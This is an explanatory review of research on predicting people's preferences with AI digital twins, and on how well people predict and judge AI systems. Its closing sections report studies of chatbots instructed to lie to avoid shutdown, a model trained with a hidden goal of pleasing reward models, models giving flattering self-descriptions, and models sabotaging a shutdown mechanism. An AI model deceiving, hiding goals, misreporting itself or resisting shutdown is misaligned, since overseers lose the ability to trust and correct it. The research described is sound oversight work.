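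If everyone wanted the same things, two different people's choices would also correlate at 0.49. The correlation was only 0.22, so people's preferences must differ. The researchers estimate that, for an average pair of stories, 80% of people truly prefer one life and 20% the other. Careless answers change the observed split to 71% and 29%. Someone who always predicted the more popular life would therefore match people's choices 71% of the time, and someone who knew each person's true preference would match 85%.

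| Prediction of a person's choice | Matches |
|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% |
| Another person's own choice | 61% |
| GPT-5.4, answering immediately | 66% |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning first | 68% |
| The life that most people truly prefer | 71% |
| The person's own choice four weeks earlier | 74% |
| The life that this person truly prefers | 85% |

GPT-5.4 came close to the best possible score for a judge who knows only what most people want. It correctly identified the majority's preference for an estimated 86% of pairs when it answered immediately and 92% when it reasoned first. The margins of error for both estimates include 100%.

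The human score of 61% is less impressive, but people in the study were saying which life they wanted for themselves, not predicting anyone else's choice. 61% is what they would have scored by assuming that a stranger shared all their preferences. They might have done better if asked to guess which life most Americans would choose.

### Telling the model who is choosing

GPT-5.4 would have needed information about the individual to score above 71%. The researchers therefore reran the test with each person's age, gender, marital status and number of children. In another version, they added the person's answers to eight questions about attitudes to work, money, risk, living a long time and similar topics. Neither version meaningfully improved the model's predictions.

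This failure is striking because someone's attitude to living a long time ought to help predict whether they would choose a longer life. The eight answers may have been too crude to help with choices between whole lives, or GPT-5.4 may have been unable to use the information in them. The researchers suspect that language models don't learn much about how preferences vary with people's characteristics, because much of their training data contains little information about who wrote it. They also say their study can't establish whether a model can reveal the preferences of specific individuals.

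The model also mispredicted some of what people want in general. The researchers used people's choices to estimate how much income they would give up for a longer life. The estimates imply that GPT-5.4's predictions overstated the value people place on longevity by about 45% when it answered immediately, though this difference could be due to chance. When it reasoned first, its predictions put that value at more than twice what people's choices implied, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Reasoning increased this error even though it made the model better at predicting choices. A similar error would matter in a hospital, where relatives already lean toward treatment.

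When the model answered immediately, the order of the stories affected its choices about five times as strongly as it affected people's, and in the opposite direction.

### Predicting what a reader sees

Personal information did help in a study of social media. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Values?*, asked 1,079 Americans to rate how strongly posts from X expressed each of 19 values from a newer version of Schwartz's list. Each person rated 30 posts. One post pointed out that not all disabilities are visible. Everyone who rated it thought it strongly expressed concern for equality and didn't express tradition, but they disagreed about whether it expressed humility, perhaps because some took it as a reminder not to judge strangers quickly.

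The target here is the reader, and the question is how well another person or a model can predict which values that reader sees in a post. The researchers scored this with the rank correlation between two sets of ratings for the same post:

| Compared with one reader's ratings | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with no extra training | 0.165 |
| Another reader | 0.201 |
| The average of the other readers | 0.260 |
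| GPT-4o trained on posts that readers agreed about | 0.294 |
| The trained model, adjusted to this reader | 0.334 |

These numbers are low partly because of how the researchers measured agreement. If two readers each see one value in a post, but different ones, their correlation is about −0.05, even though they agree that the other 17 values are absent. The comparisons between rows are therefore more informative than the correlations.

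To adjust GPT-4o's predictions, the researchers first had 51 people rate the same 30 posts, and used the ratings to find 25 questions that captured most of the ways people disagreed. All the readers in the main study answered those questions. The researchers then trained a statistical model to combine each reader's answers with GPT-4o's predictions, and tested it on posts that weren't in its training data.

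The adjusted model's correlation was 0.133 higher than another reader's. About 70% of that gain came from learning what readers in general see in posts, and the rest came from adjusting to the individual. The adjustment was largest for humility, caring and dependability, the values on which readers disagreed most.

The 25 questions may have helped here, when the eight about attitudes to life didn't, because the researchers had chosen those 25 to reveal disagreement. The statistical model could also learn from many other readers what each answer implied. GPT-5.4 had no such examples, so it had to infer from someone's attitude to risk what life they would choose.

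The human comparison has the same weakness as the one in the life-stories study. The other readers reported what they saw in a post, and nobody asked them to predict what this reader would see. A close friend of the reader might have done better than a random stranger, and perhaps better than the model.

Readers also seem to have projected their own values onto the posts. For 8 of the 19 values, including achievement and personal security, how strongly a reader held the value helped predict how strongly they saw it in posts. Nobody asked the people who wrote the posts what they valued, so the study can't show which readers understood them correctly. A model that predicts a reader's judgments well will also reproduce that reader's mistakes.

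### Values inferred from a month of chat

In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) tested whether a language model could learn a person's values from casual conversation. Twenty people texted a chatbot for a month, sending an average of about 159 messages each. The model then used the chats to predict how each person would answer a 57-question survey based on Schwartz's theory of values. Its predictions matched people's own answers moderately well, but it overestimated how much they valued self-direction and underestimated how much they valued tradition.

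Tradition was one of the values that friends and partners judged best in the Polish study. They may have seen someone go to church or insist on a family custom, things that might never come up in a chat about work. But the study measured whether judges could tell who valued tradition more than others, and a judge can do that well while rating everyone too low.

The participants then spent two hours reviewing a map of the topics they had discussed, the model's attempts to answer questions as they would, and its explanations for its conclusions about their values. Some found it useful to see themselves from the outside. Others objected that the model made too much of passing remarks, missed cultural nuances or stereotyped them.

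By the end, 13 of the 20 participants were convinced that AI can understand human values. The exercise may have changed how they saw their own values, as may also have happened with the people who trained an AI agent to make their care decisions. They might also have accepted a description that would fit most people. No friend read the same chats and tried the same survey, so we can't tell whether the model understood them better than a person would have.

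Yun and colleagues worry that a chatbot could mislead people by appearing to understand them, which they call "weaponized empathy". A chatbot could do this without being very accurate, as long as its users believed it knew them well.

### Tests with an agreed answer

Language models have a much larger lead over people on tests of emotional intelligence. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave each of six models five standard tests ten times. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people who took the tests when psychologists first developed them. Those people were mostly students, university staff and online workers.

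In one question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test taker must choose whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The best answer is presumably relief. Because Alfonso is fictional, the test's designers couldn't ask him what he felt, so they took the correct answers from a theory about which situations produce which emotions. In another test, experts decided which answers were correct.

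In three of the five tests, the questions are about how best to handle an emotion, not what someone feels. One example is what to do when a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before a meeting. A high score on these tests shows that the models can identify what psychologists recommend.

Some of the questions may have been in the models' training data, since several of the tests are available online. But ChatGPT-4 also wrote new questions and answers, and these tests were about as hard for people as the originals. This suggests that it had learned more than the answers to particular questions.

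This knowledge of people in general extends to personality. Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2025), in *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, found that AI models were better than most laypeople and academic experts at predicting how strongly answers to personality questions are related, such as whether someone enjoys parties and whether they talk to strangers. Knowing these correlations helps a judge guess one fact about a person from another, but the guess will be wrong for someone who enjoys parties and rarely talks to strangers.

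The emotional intelligence tests contain no such exceptions, because their characters exist only in a few sentences of text. A real man in Alfonso's position might feel regret, perhaps because the supervisor, though harsh with everyone, had twice saved his job. A friend who knew this could correctly answer "regret" and still lose a point on the test.

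## How much of a machine's accuracy is knowledge of the individual

A model can predict many of a real person's answers from how people usually react, without any information about that person. GPT-5.4's choices between life stories were nearly as accurate as this general knowledge allows, and adding a few facts about each person didn't improve them. Other researchers have given models far more information about each person, sometimes hundreds of that person's answers. The published scores are high, but much of each score may not depend on information about the individual.

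### How a digital twin is built

Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Twin-2K-500*, surveyed 2,058 Americans for nearly two and a half hours each, spread over four sessions. The questions covered personality, reasoning, attitudes to money and much else. The researchers built each person's digital twin in three steps:

1. They set aside the person's answers to 88 questions. Of these, 48 came from classic experiments on judgment and 40 asked whether the person would buy a product at a given price.
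2. They wrote out the other questions and the person's answers as text, and gave this to a language model, GPT-4.1 mini.
3. They asked the model to answer the 88 questions as that person would.

On a yes-or-no question, the twin scores 100% if its answer matches the person's and 0% if it doesn't. On a scale, the twin's score falls in proportion to how far its answer is from the person's. If the person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by a sixth of the range and scores 83%. The twins averaged 71.7%. When the participants answered the same questions again a few weeks later, they scored 81.7% against their own earlier answers. Normalized accuracy is the twins' score divided by the participants' score, which here is about 88%.

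Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, built twins of 1,052 Americans from two-hour interviews. Earp and colleagues cited this study in support of a personal preference predictor. *Synthetic Personalities* (Kinzinger and Hartmann, 2026) gives the study's original results for the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. Normalized accuracy was 0.83 for twins based on interviews, 0.86 when the researchers added survey answers, and 0.74 for twins that had only demographic facts such as age and race.

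### Why a high normalized score can mean very little

Dividing accuracy by retest consistency allows for noise in people's own answers, but it raises every score, including those of predictors that use no information about the person.

Suppose half the people in a town answer 3 on a scale from 1 to 7, and the other half answer 5. A model with no information about any individual predicts 4 for everyone. It is always off by one point out of a possible six, so it scores 83.3%. If people's answers shift by half a point on average when they answer again, their retest consistency is 91.7%. The model's normalized accuracy is then 83.3 / 91.7, or 91%, although it can't tell the people who answer 3 from those who answer 5.

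Something similar happens with the real data. Random answers scored 59.2% in the test by Toubia and colleagues, or 72% after normalizing. Ahn and colleagues reconstructed the test and added a predictor that used the average of the other participants' answers as its prediction for each person. It reached 92.6% of retest consistency, while the twins, which had hundreds of answers from each person, reached 89.0%.

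The rule had an advantage because it used other people's answers to the same questions and the twins didn't. Someone with a new question has no average answer to use. The twins may therefore still be useful, but the comparison shows that a score of 88% is not evidence of knowledge of the individual. Researchers rarely make this comparison. Ahn and colleagues reviewed 52 studies that applied such predictions and found six that checked them against each participant's answers to several questions. None of the six reported how well the average answer would have done.

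### Subtracting the average

A better test asks whether a twin can tell people apart. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, invited the Twin-2K-500 participants back for 19 new studies, on topics such as hiring algorithms, privacy and sharing misinformation. GPT-4.1 predicted their answers from different amounts of information:

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Average correlation across people |
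|---|---|---|
| None (random answers, no model) | 62.9% | 0.001 |
| None | 73.4% | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 74.6% | 0.145 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 74.8% | 0.197 |

The full set of answers improved accuracy by only 1.4 points over no information, and its 0.2-point gain over demographic facts could be due to chance. The full set improved the correlation much more.

Peng and colleagues explain the difference with two people of similar background who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. A model that knows only their demographics might predict 3 for both. A model with full information might predict 3 and 5. All four predictions are off by one point, so the two pairs are equally accurate, but only the second puts the two people in the right order.

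Even so, a correlation of about 0.20 is low, equivalent to 60% accuracy on an evenly split yes-or-no question. The twins' answers were also closer to those GPT-4.1 gave with no personal information than to the real people's answers.

In the first of two further analyses, Ahn and colleagues correlated these predictions with each person's answers across questions. The mean correlation was 0.350 for the twins and 0.415 for the average of other people's answers. The average was bound to do fairly well on this measure, but the twins could have matched it and then improved on it by using the information they had about the person.

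The researchers then subtracted each question's average from both the answers and the predictions, leaving only how people differed from the average. The twins' predictions explained 4.4% of this variation in the new studies and 5.3% in the original survey, where even a perfect judge could explain only 61.2% because of noise.

The twins did use information about each person. When the researchers swapped the predictions among participants, the share of variation explained fell from 4.4% to almost zero. But the records contained more information than the twins used. From the same records, an ordinary statistical model explained 15.4% of the variation in the original survey, about three times as much as the twins. The model had learned from other participants' data how each answer relates to the rest, while the twins had to infer those relationships without that data.

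Newer language models haven't clearly changed this. Peng and colleagues got no better results with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (Zhang and Ma, 2026) repeated the Twin-2K-500 test with six models, including DeepSeek V4-Flash and Gemma 4, and accuracy ranged from 67.8% to 72.0%. Correlations across people were mostly below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no better than chance. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (Wang, Hunt and colleagues, 2026) found that twins could reproduce the average results of experiments but gave little information about which people differed from the average.

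### Errors about unusual people

A model that stays close to the average will do worst with people who are far from it. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four older models the Facebook posts of 125 people and had them fill in a personality questionnaire as each person would. On openness to experience, scored from 1 to 5, GPT-4 was off by 0.50 points on average, while Gemma, a much smaller model, was off by 0.47 without reading any posts.

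Most of these Facebook users scored high on openness, with a median of 4.25, so a model could do well by assuming that everyone is open. GPT-4's errors are consistent with that assumption, at about 0.2 points for the most open quarter of users, 0.4 for the middle half and 1.1 for the least open quarter.

Staying near the average also gave Cronbach's teacher the smallest errors overall. But if the pupils' IQs follow a bell curve, a pupil 32 points above average would typically get an estimate only about 5 points above average. Any judge with weak evidence who wants to keep overall error small has to make large errors about unusual people. Only better evidence about those people can reduce both these large errors and the overall error.

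Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were less accurate for people with less education or lower incomes, and for people whose political views or religious attendance were not moderate.

A person can also be unusual for their group, like a truck driver who loves ballet. *PERSONAMEM-V2* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models notice such preferences in long chat histories. Its 1,000 imaginary users, created with GPT-5, reveal their preferences in passing, for instance by asking for help with an email that mentions what they like to eat. When a user later asks for something, the model has to choose which of four sensible replies suits that user or, in another version, write its own.

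GPT-5 and its smaller variants were right 40% to 55% of the time, and guessing among four replies would score 25%. Across all the OpenAI models tested, accuracy depended on how well the preference fit a stereotype:

| User's preference | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fits a stereotype of people like the user | 48.9% |
| Neutral | 41.6% |
| Goes against the stereotype | 33.0% |

The models also confused users with other people, and their accuracy was only 17.5% when a preference in the chat belonged to someone else. Removing irrelevant conversations from the history didn't help, which suggests the models could find the relevant remarks but didn't draw the right conclusions from them. Since the users were imaginary and a language model decided what counted as a stereotype, the exact percentages may not carry over to real people.

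Later models do better on similar tests, though the scores aren't directly comparable. *JARVIS-Bench* (2026) tested 54 models on inferring unstated preferences from records of people's daily lives. GPT-5.4 scored 62.6%, ahead of GPT-5. The hardest questions required combining evidence from different areas of someone's life. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tested whether models can recognize the answer a particular user would prefer, and the best model scored below 76% in every subject area. Models with no information about the user also beat chance, apparently because most people's preferences overlap.

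### Erring toward the typical person or toward oneself

Relatives and models make different mistakes. A daughter may assume that her father shares her values, while a model with weak evidence about him predicts that his values are like most people's. How accurate each guess is depends on how similar the father is to his daughter and to most people.

Suppose that 70 of 100 fathers would refuse a treatment and 30 would accept it. Their daughters' own wishes split the same way, but each daughter is no more likely to agree with her father than a stranger would be. The model predicts refusal, the most common answer, for every father, while each daughter predicts that her father would choose what she would choose for herself.

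| Father would | Daughter would | Families | Model | Daughter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | Refuse | 49 | Right | Right |
| Refuse | Accept | 21 | Right | Wrong |
| Accept | Accept | 9 | Wrong | Right |
| Accept | Refuse | 21 | Wrong | Wrong |

The model is right about 70 fathers and the daughters about 58. But the model is wrong about all 30 fathers who want the treatment, while the daughters are right about 9 of them. If daughters resemble their fathers, as they often do, they will get more right. A devout man whose daughter shares his faith may be much safer with her guess than with the model's.

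Projection is still wrong more often about unusual people than about typical ones. In this example, daughters misread 30% of the fathers who would refuse and 70% of those who would accept, because a father with an uncommon wish is less likely to have a daughter who shares it. The main difference is that the model is always wrong about the same people. A man with unusual wishes might have a relative who shares them, but every hospital that used the model would get the same wrong prediction about him.

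In the last row of the table, the model and the daughter agree and both are wrong. A doctor might take their agreement as confirmation, although neither answer is based on evidence about the father. Disagreement would be more useful here, because it would at least give the doctor a reason to look for that evidence.

Real judges mix these errors. Relatives also use what they know about people in general, and a language model's idea of the typical person can be wrong. In one task in Twin-2K-500, about 30% of people chose the best strategy, but all the twins did. In another, people imagined a flu with a 10% chance of killing them and a vaccine that would prevent it but carried a 5% chance of death. About 45% of people refused the vaccine, compared with 4% of the twins. In their repeat, Zhang and Ma report refusal rates between 0.2% and 9.4% for newer models. A hospital that relied on such twins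 would rarely learn that a patient might refuse.

### Richer data

The best evidence that models can do better comes from the study by Park and colleagues, who have since repeated their analysis with a much newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. They removed survey questions that closely resembled anything in the interviews and compared the twins with the most common answer to each question. The last column, calculated from their results, shows how much each method closed the gap between the accuracy of the most common answer and people's own retest consistency.

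| Prediction | Correct | Normalized | Share of the distance covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 75% | 0% |
| Twin from demographics | 60.4% | 76% | 5% |
| Twin from interview | 69.4% | 87% | 50% |
| Twin from interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% | 67% |
| Fine-tuned model with interview and survey | 75.2% | 95% | 79% |
| Person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% | 100% |

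Without telling people apart, the best strategy is to predict the most common answer for everyone, which is right 59.3% of the time. Any accuracy above that has to come from distinguishing between people. The normalized scores make the demographic twins look fairly accurate, even though they captured almost nothing about individuals. These scores also understate the value of the interviews.

Better evidence also made accuracy more even across political and educational groups. The gap between the best- and worst-predicted political groups fell from 7.9 points for demographic twins to 5.2 points for twins with both interviews and surveys, and the gap by education fell from 6.9 points to 2.7. The remaining political gap is no larger than the gap in how consistently those groups repeated their own answers.

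Some of the improvement came from people having already given the answers in their interviews. They stated the answers to about one in ten of the survey questions, and gave some basis for inferring the answers to about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work. Three of the researchers co-founded a company that develops such simulations, though they collected the data and did the first analysis before founding it.

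These results seem to contradict those of Ahn and colleagues, who found that richer descriptions helped only a little. The newer model may be part of the reason, but the questions probably matter more. The General Social Survey covers politics, religion and family, which people talk about when they tell their life story. Many of the Twin-2K-500 questions were puzzles about judgment, and knowing someone's personality may not help much in predicting their answers. On ten questions about government policies, Ahn and colleagues' twins explained about 13 of the 56 percentage points of variation that came from people's lasting views on particular questions, compared with 0.4 of 50 on 29 other questions.

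Park and colleagues found the same limit when people played games for real money, such as deciding how much to share with a stranger. Twins built from interviews and surveys predicted these choices no better than twins built from demographics, or than guessing the average choice for everyone. People's accounts of their lives may not show what they do when money is at stake.

Kinzinger and Hartmann built twins of 500 people from a German household survey that asks each person hundreds of questions on topics such as work, family and spending. Their predictions improved as they added more answers, though the last quarter of the information helped less. The best correlation across people was 0.59, three times the figure Peng and colleagues reported. Questions in a household survey are often closely related, which probably makes a missing answer easier to infer.

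### Fine-tuning and asking

Fine-tuning, or training a model further on examples of the task, raised the score of Park and colleagues' smaller model from 69.0% to 75.2%. The examples were other participants' answers to the same survey questions. Jiang and colleagues trained a small model that scored 53.8% on their multiple-choice test, compared with 45.6% for the chat version of GPT-5. None of the users in the test had appeared in the small model's training.

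But the two fine-tuned models that Ahn and colleagues examined became worse at predicting individuals' views on particular questions. The answers predicted by one of them, trained on the earlier survey, varied almost as widely as real people's, but were too often matched to the wrong people. In another set of experiments, a fine-tuned model explained 7.6% of the differences between people in studies it had trained on and only 0.7% in new ones. Fine-tuning seems to work when new questions resemble those in training. That would suit a preference predictor for common medical decisions, if researchers could first collect enough patients' answers to questions about those decisions.

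Asking the person works better than any of this. In Twin-2K-500, people's own earlier answers to a question recovered 58% of their lasting, question-specific views, while the twins recovered about 10%. The most useful questions are the ones closest to the decision. When Zhang and Ma predicted answers to a personality questionnaire, a small set of closely related answers worked nearly as well as all the information they had about the person.

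The father's answers to a few questions about ventilators, dependence and risk would therefore help a preference predictor or his daughter more than years of his email about other things. He would have to give those answers before the stroke.

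## Experiments in which people predict and judge AI systems

So far, the target has nearly always been a person, but when people supervise an AI system, they are the judges and the system is the target. Researchers can put a model in the same situation hundreds of times and count what it does, which they can't do with a person. This lets them score judges against the model's behavior rather than its account of itself. Experiments have tested whether people can predict what a model is able to do, predict what it will choose or answer, and tell whether it is lying to them.

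### Predicting what a model can do

If someone can solve college physics problems, they can almost certainly do long division. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied how people make this kind of inference about language models. Participants estimated how likely a model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how a model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 examples, with questions from 79 tasks in subjects such as law, mathematics and literature.

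For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, seeing a model's answer to one didn't change what people expected on the other. When it did, it sometimes misled them. People who saw a correct answer to an economics problem became more confident that the model could do a simple sum, but Llama-2 70B got the economics problem right and the sum wrong. It also worked out which position a soccer player ended up in after several swaps, then failed an almost identical question.

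Vafa and colleagues argue that a more capable model can serve its users worse. Suppose model A can do only arithmetic, while model B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A's users soon learn to give it only arithmetic, and all its answers are right. B's users see it solve hard calculus problems and trust it with all three kinds of problem. If they ask equal numbers of each, a third of B's answers are wrong.

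There is little evidence that this happens with real models. The researchers scored eight models on how well people's expectations fit the models' actual answers. GPT-4 scored best when wrongly trusting a model counted as no worse than wrongly doubting it, and worst when users would rely on a model only if they were 99% sure of it. But the second score depends almost entirely on how much people trust a model on questions it gets wrong, which works out at a little over 60% for all eight models, with GPT-4 only a point or two above the lowest. The researchers also estimated people's expectations with a program trained on the survey, rather than asking people about each model.

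Other experiments also suggest that people expect a machine's abilities to resemble a person's. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, found that people expect tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for AI. Someone who sees a chatbot fail an easy puzzle may therefore assume it can't solve much harder ones, even if it can. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people expected an AI agent's abilities to be correlated, and still did after seeing evidence against it. They also overestimated how well the agents would perform relative to them.

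These expectations would be sensible for a human stranger, since someone who is good at one kind of problem is often good at others. The mistake is to apply a baseline drawn from people to an AI system.

### Predicting what a model will choose

People make a similar mistake about preferences. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, gave 300 Americans nine decisions about gambling, waiting for money, sharing it and playing simple games. The participants then predicted what an AI chatbot would choose, on average, when told to decide on behalf of a human user. They earned a bonus for each prediction that came close to the real answer, which the researchers got from GPT-4o. These are four of the nine results:

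| Decision | People's own average | Their prediction for the chatbot | GPT-4o's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Tokens given to a stranger, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| The same, when the stranger receives double | 29 | 33 | 64 |
| Chance of cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |

In eight of the nine decisions, people correctly guessed whether GPT-4o would choose more or less than people do, but their average prediction was only 8% to 20% of the way from the human average to GPT-4o's. They guessed the wrong direction for the gamble in the first row.

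Participants also projected their own preferences. Someone who gave the stranger 20 tokens more than average predicted that the chatbot would give about 7 more than other participants predicted. In a second experiment, 300 other people predicted the average choices of human participants. They projected about as much, but their average predictions were much more accurate. For example, they expected 56% of people to cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma, and 55% did.

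A person's own choice is much weaker evidence about a chatbot than about other people. All the participants were predicting the same average answer from the chatbot, so generous and selfish people had no reason to make different predictions. The study by He and colleagues found no sign that people who used AI more often were more accurate or projected their own choices onto the chatbot much less. They expect people to project onto newer models too, though those models may not share GPT-4o's quirks.

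He and colleagues also show mathematically that a better-aligned model can leave such users worse off. Suppose a woman has no time to research how much to give to a charity. Her guess would miss the best amount for her by $10. An AI system would miss by $22, but she believes its errors are half their real size, so she expects it to miss by $11 and decides for herself. A new version would miss by $18. She expects it to miss by $9, lets it decide, and ends up $8 further from the best amount than if she had guessed.

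### Do a model's explanations help?

Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, tested whether a chatbot's explanations of its answers make it easier to predict. Their 28 volunteers read a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then predicted its answer to a related question. For example, the first question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second whether it could outrun a sports car. In the second phase, the volunteers also read GPT-4's explanation of its original answer.

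| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions | 61.4% | 63.4% |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.21 | 4.38 |

Hong and Roth's results with human volunteers hardly support their conclusion that explanations help. With about 700 predictions in each phase, a 2-point improvement could easily be chance. Confidence rose much more. Like long-term couples, the volunteers may have had a richer picture of their target without being much better at predicting it.

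Explanations seemed to help most when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. For instance, an explanation that mentioned free school lunches for poorer children let one volunteer work out how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up about lunches. Persuasive but irrelevant explanations sometimes led people to abandon a correct prediction. When the new question reversed an assumption in the original one, volunteers did worse than chance, predicting correctly 36% of the time without an explanation and 40% with one.

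### Asking a model about itself

Instead of explaining one answer, a model can describe how it generally behaves. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, checked such descriptions for 12 models on nine tests of behavior, including lying under pressure, cheating on tasks and giving in to users who wrongly contradict them. In the last of these, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer in each of many academic subjects, then asked the model to predict those rates. They scored each prediction by its correlation with the model's measured behavior across situations:

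| What they used to predict a model's behavior | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Its prediction about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its prediction about itself, after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its prediction about "capable AI agents in general", from the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves, from the same questions | 0.35 |
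| Other models' measured behavior | 0.53 |

In Cronbach's terms, the models had some stereotype accuracy about AI systems but almost no accuracy about themselves. A supervisor would learn no more by asking a model how it would behave than by asking it how AI systems in general would behave, and the answer would be more flattering. For behaviors where a high rate was harmful, models predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

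The newest models in the study, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, were not detectably better at this, though the study could have missed a small improvement. Blandfort and Pawar suggest that models learn from their training text how AI assistants usually behave, but that nothing in training rewards them for keeping track of their own tendencies. When the researchers trained models on records of the models' own behavior, the models learned to predict some of it, but the training also changed that behavior.

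No people took part, so the study can't show how much a model's flattering description of itself would mislead supervisors. They might discount it, as an employer discounts a job applicant's.

Models are more informative about particular cases. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 questions about the same case. In one set of cases, the model read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to work out which of them is the werewolf. It then estimated the probability that a certain player was the werewolf, said whether it would vote that player out, and accepted or refused bets on whether that player was the werewolf. The other cases were about screening patients for kidney disease and predicting the results of social science experiments.

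If a model has something like a belief about a player, one number should account for all its answers about that player. Smolin and Wilder inferred that number from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, their method ranked pairs of answers correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and a single stated probability was over 90% as useful for prediction as all the other answers combined. Weaker models were much less predictable and often changed their decisions when the researchers reworded the same choice.

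This doesn't contradict Blandfort and Pawar. A model that labels a player as probably the werewolf can use the same transcript when it votes. Estimating how often it gives in to pressure would require information from hundreds of other conversations that it can't access.

Greater coherence does not necessarily make capable models easier for people to predict. Smolin and Wilder's observer was a statistical model fitted to many of the same AI system's earlier answers, not a person relying on experience of other people. A model's beliefs can also change as it reasons. When the researchers had two models reason about the same case several times, about half the variation in their stated probabilities typically depended on which line of reasoning they happened to follow. So a supervisor who questions one copy of a model may learn less than expected about what another copy will do.

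### Telling which AI is lying

A model's statements are less useful if it is trying to mislead. *RogueAI* (Candussio, Ballarin and colleagues, 2026) turned this problem into a detective game, which ran for three days at an Italian science festival. Each player questioned two chatbots about an incident, such as an offensive email sent from the festival's account. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4.1 and had instructions to persuade the player not to shut them off, but only one was allowed to lie. Players could ask each chatbot up to four questions before choosing which one to shut off.

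Players picked the deceptive chatbot in 235 of 415 completed games, or 56.6%. The margin of error is about 5 points, so they did slightly better than guessing. People do about as well with human liars. Bond and DePaulo's results imply that people would pick the liar out of a pair about 56% of the time, if impressions of honesty follow a bell curve.

Neither asking more questions nor asking about facts such as times and access logs clearly helped. Players who directly accused a chatbot were right 50.6% of the time, compared with 60.2% for other players, a difference only just small enough to be plausibly due to chance. Accusations may give a liar a chance to deny everything convincingly, or players may make them after settling on the wrong suspect.

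The deceptive chatbot did leave clues in how it spoke:

| Average for each answer | Truthful | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|
| Words | 75.1 | 70.7 |
| Questions back to the player | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| Answers containing a hedge, such as "perhaps" | 16.6% | 29.8% |

A simple statistical model that used these clues and the number of ellipses identified the deceptive chatbot in 75.6% of games. Just picking the chatbot that used fewer words was right 60.8% of the time. But the comparison is unfair to the players, because the model was trained on hundreds of games along with their answers, while players learned the answer only after making their choice. Nobody has shown how well people would do with some practice or after being told what to look for.

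The same clues might not expose a model that deceives people outside a game. The researchers instructed this chatbot to play a part and didn't require it to lie in every game. It may have been evasive because it had to improvise a cover story, which a model with a well-prepared lie wouldn't have to do. The results also come from one AI model, three stories and untrained visitors to a public demonstration.

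People can do much better when they have more evidence than a short conversation. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models would score highly, including things people wouldn't want. Reward models are programs often used to score language models during training, and their scores are meant to reflect what people want. The researchers then asked four teams, who didn't know about this goal, to look for anything worrying. Three teams, which could examine the training data and the model's internal workings, found the goal, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

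Four teams are too few to show how often such audits succeed, and the researchers had built the model with a hidden goal for the teams to find. A real model might have no single hidden goal, or one that leaves less evidence in its training data. Still, the result fits the earlier experiments with couples, in which people learned more by getting better information than by thinking harder about what they already had.

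### Reading human motives into models

Treating a machine as if it had human characteristics is called anthropomorphism. *Position: Stop Making Unscientific AGI Performance Claims* (2024) draws on work by Epley and colleagues, who argue that people explain unfamiliar agents using what they know about humans, and especially about themselves, because that knowledge comes to mind most easily. This can make people too trusting, as when participants in a study by He and colleagues assumed that a chatbot shared their preferences. It can also make them too suspicious when a machine does something that a person would do only out of malice or fear.

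Researchers can make the same mistake. *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence* (Gupta, Nutter and colleagues, 2026) argues that many studies of AI "deception" or "self-preservation" claim more than they show. It distinguishes evidence of what a model does, of what harm this causes, and of why the model does it. An experiment may show only that a model made a false statement, but leave readers believing that the model wanted to fool someone.

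One of their examples is an experiment in which some models sabotaged a mechanism for shutting them down, even when told to allow the shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated and found that much of this behavior came from ambiguous instructions and from incentives to finish the assigned task. A person who did the same would probably want to survive. As with the woman who eats cake every night, several goals fit the same behavior, and people first think of the one they would have had themselves.

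Overseers can still misjudge a model when they examine its internal activity. Gupta and colleagues tested two programs that other researchers had trained to detect deception from this activity. The programs often raised false alarms when the model was being sarcastic, playing a game of giving only wrong answers, or translating someone else's lie. They seem to have learned, at least partly, to detect topics and styles that go with deception instead of an intention to deceive.

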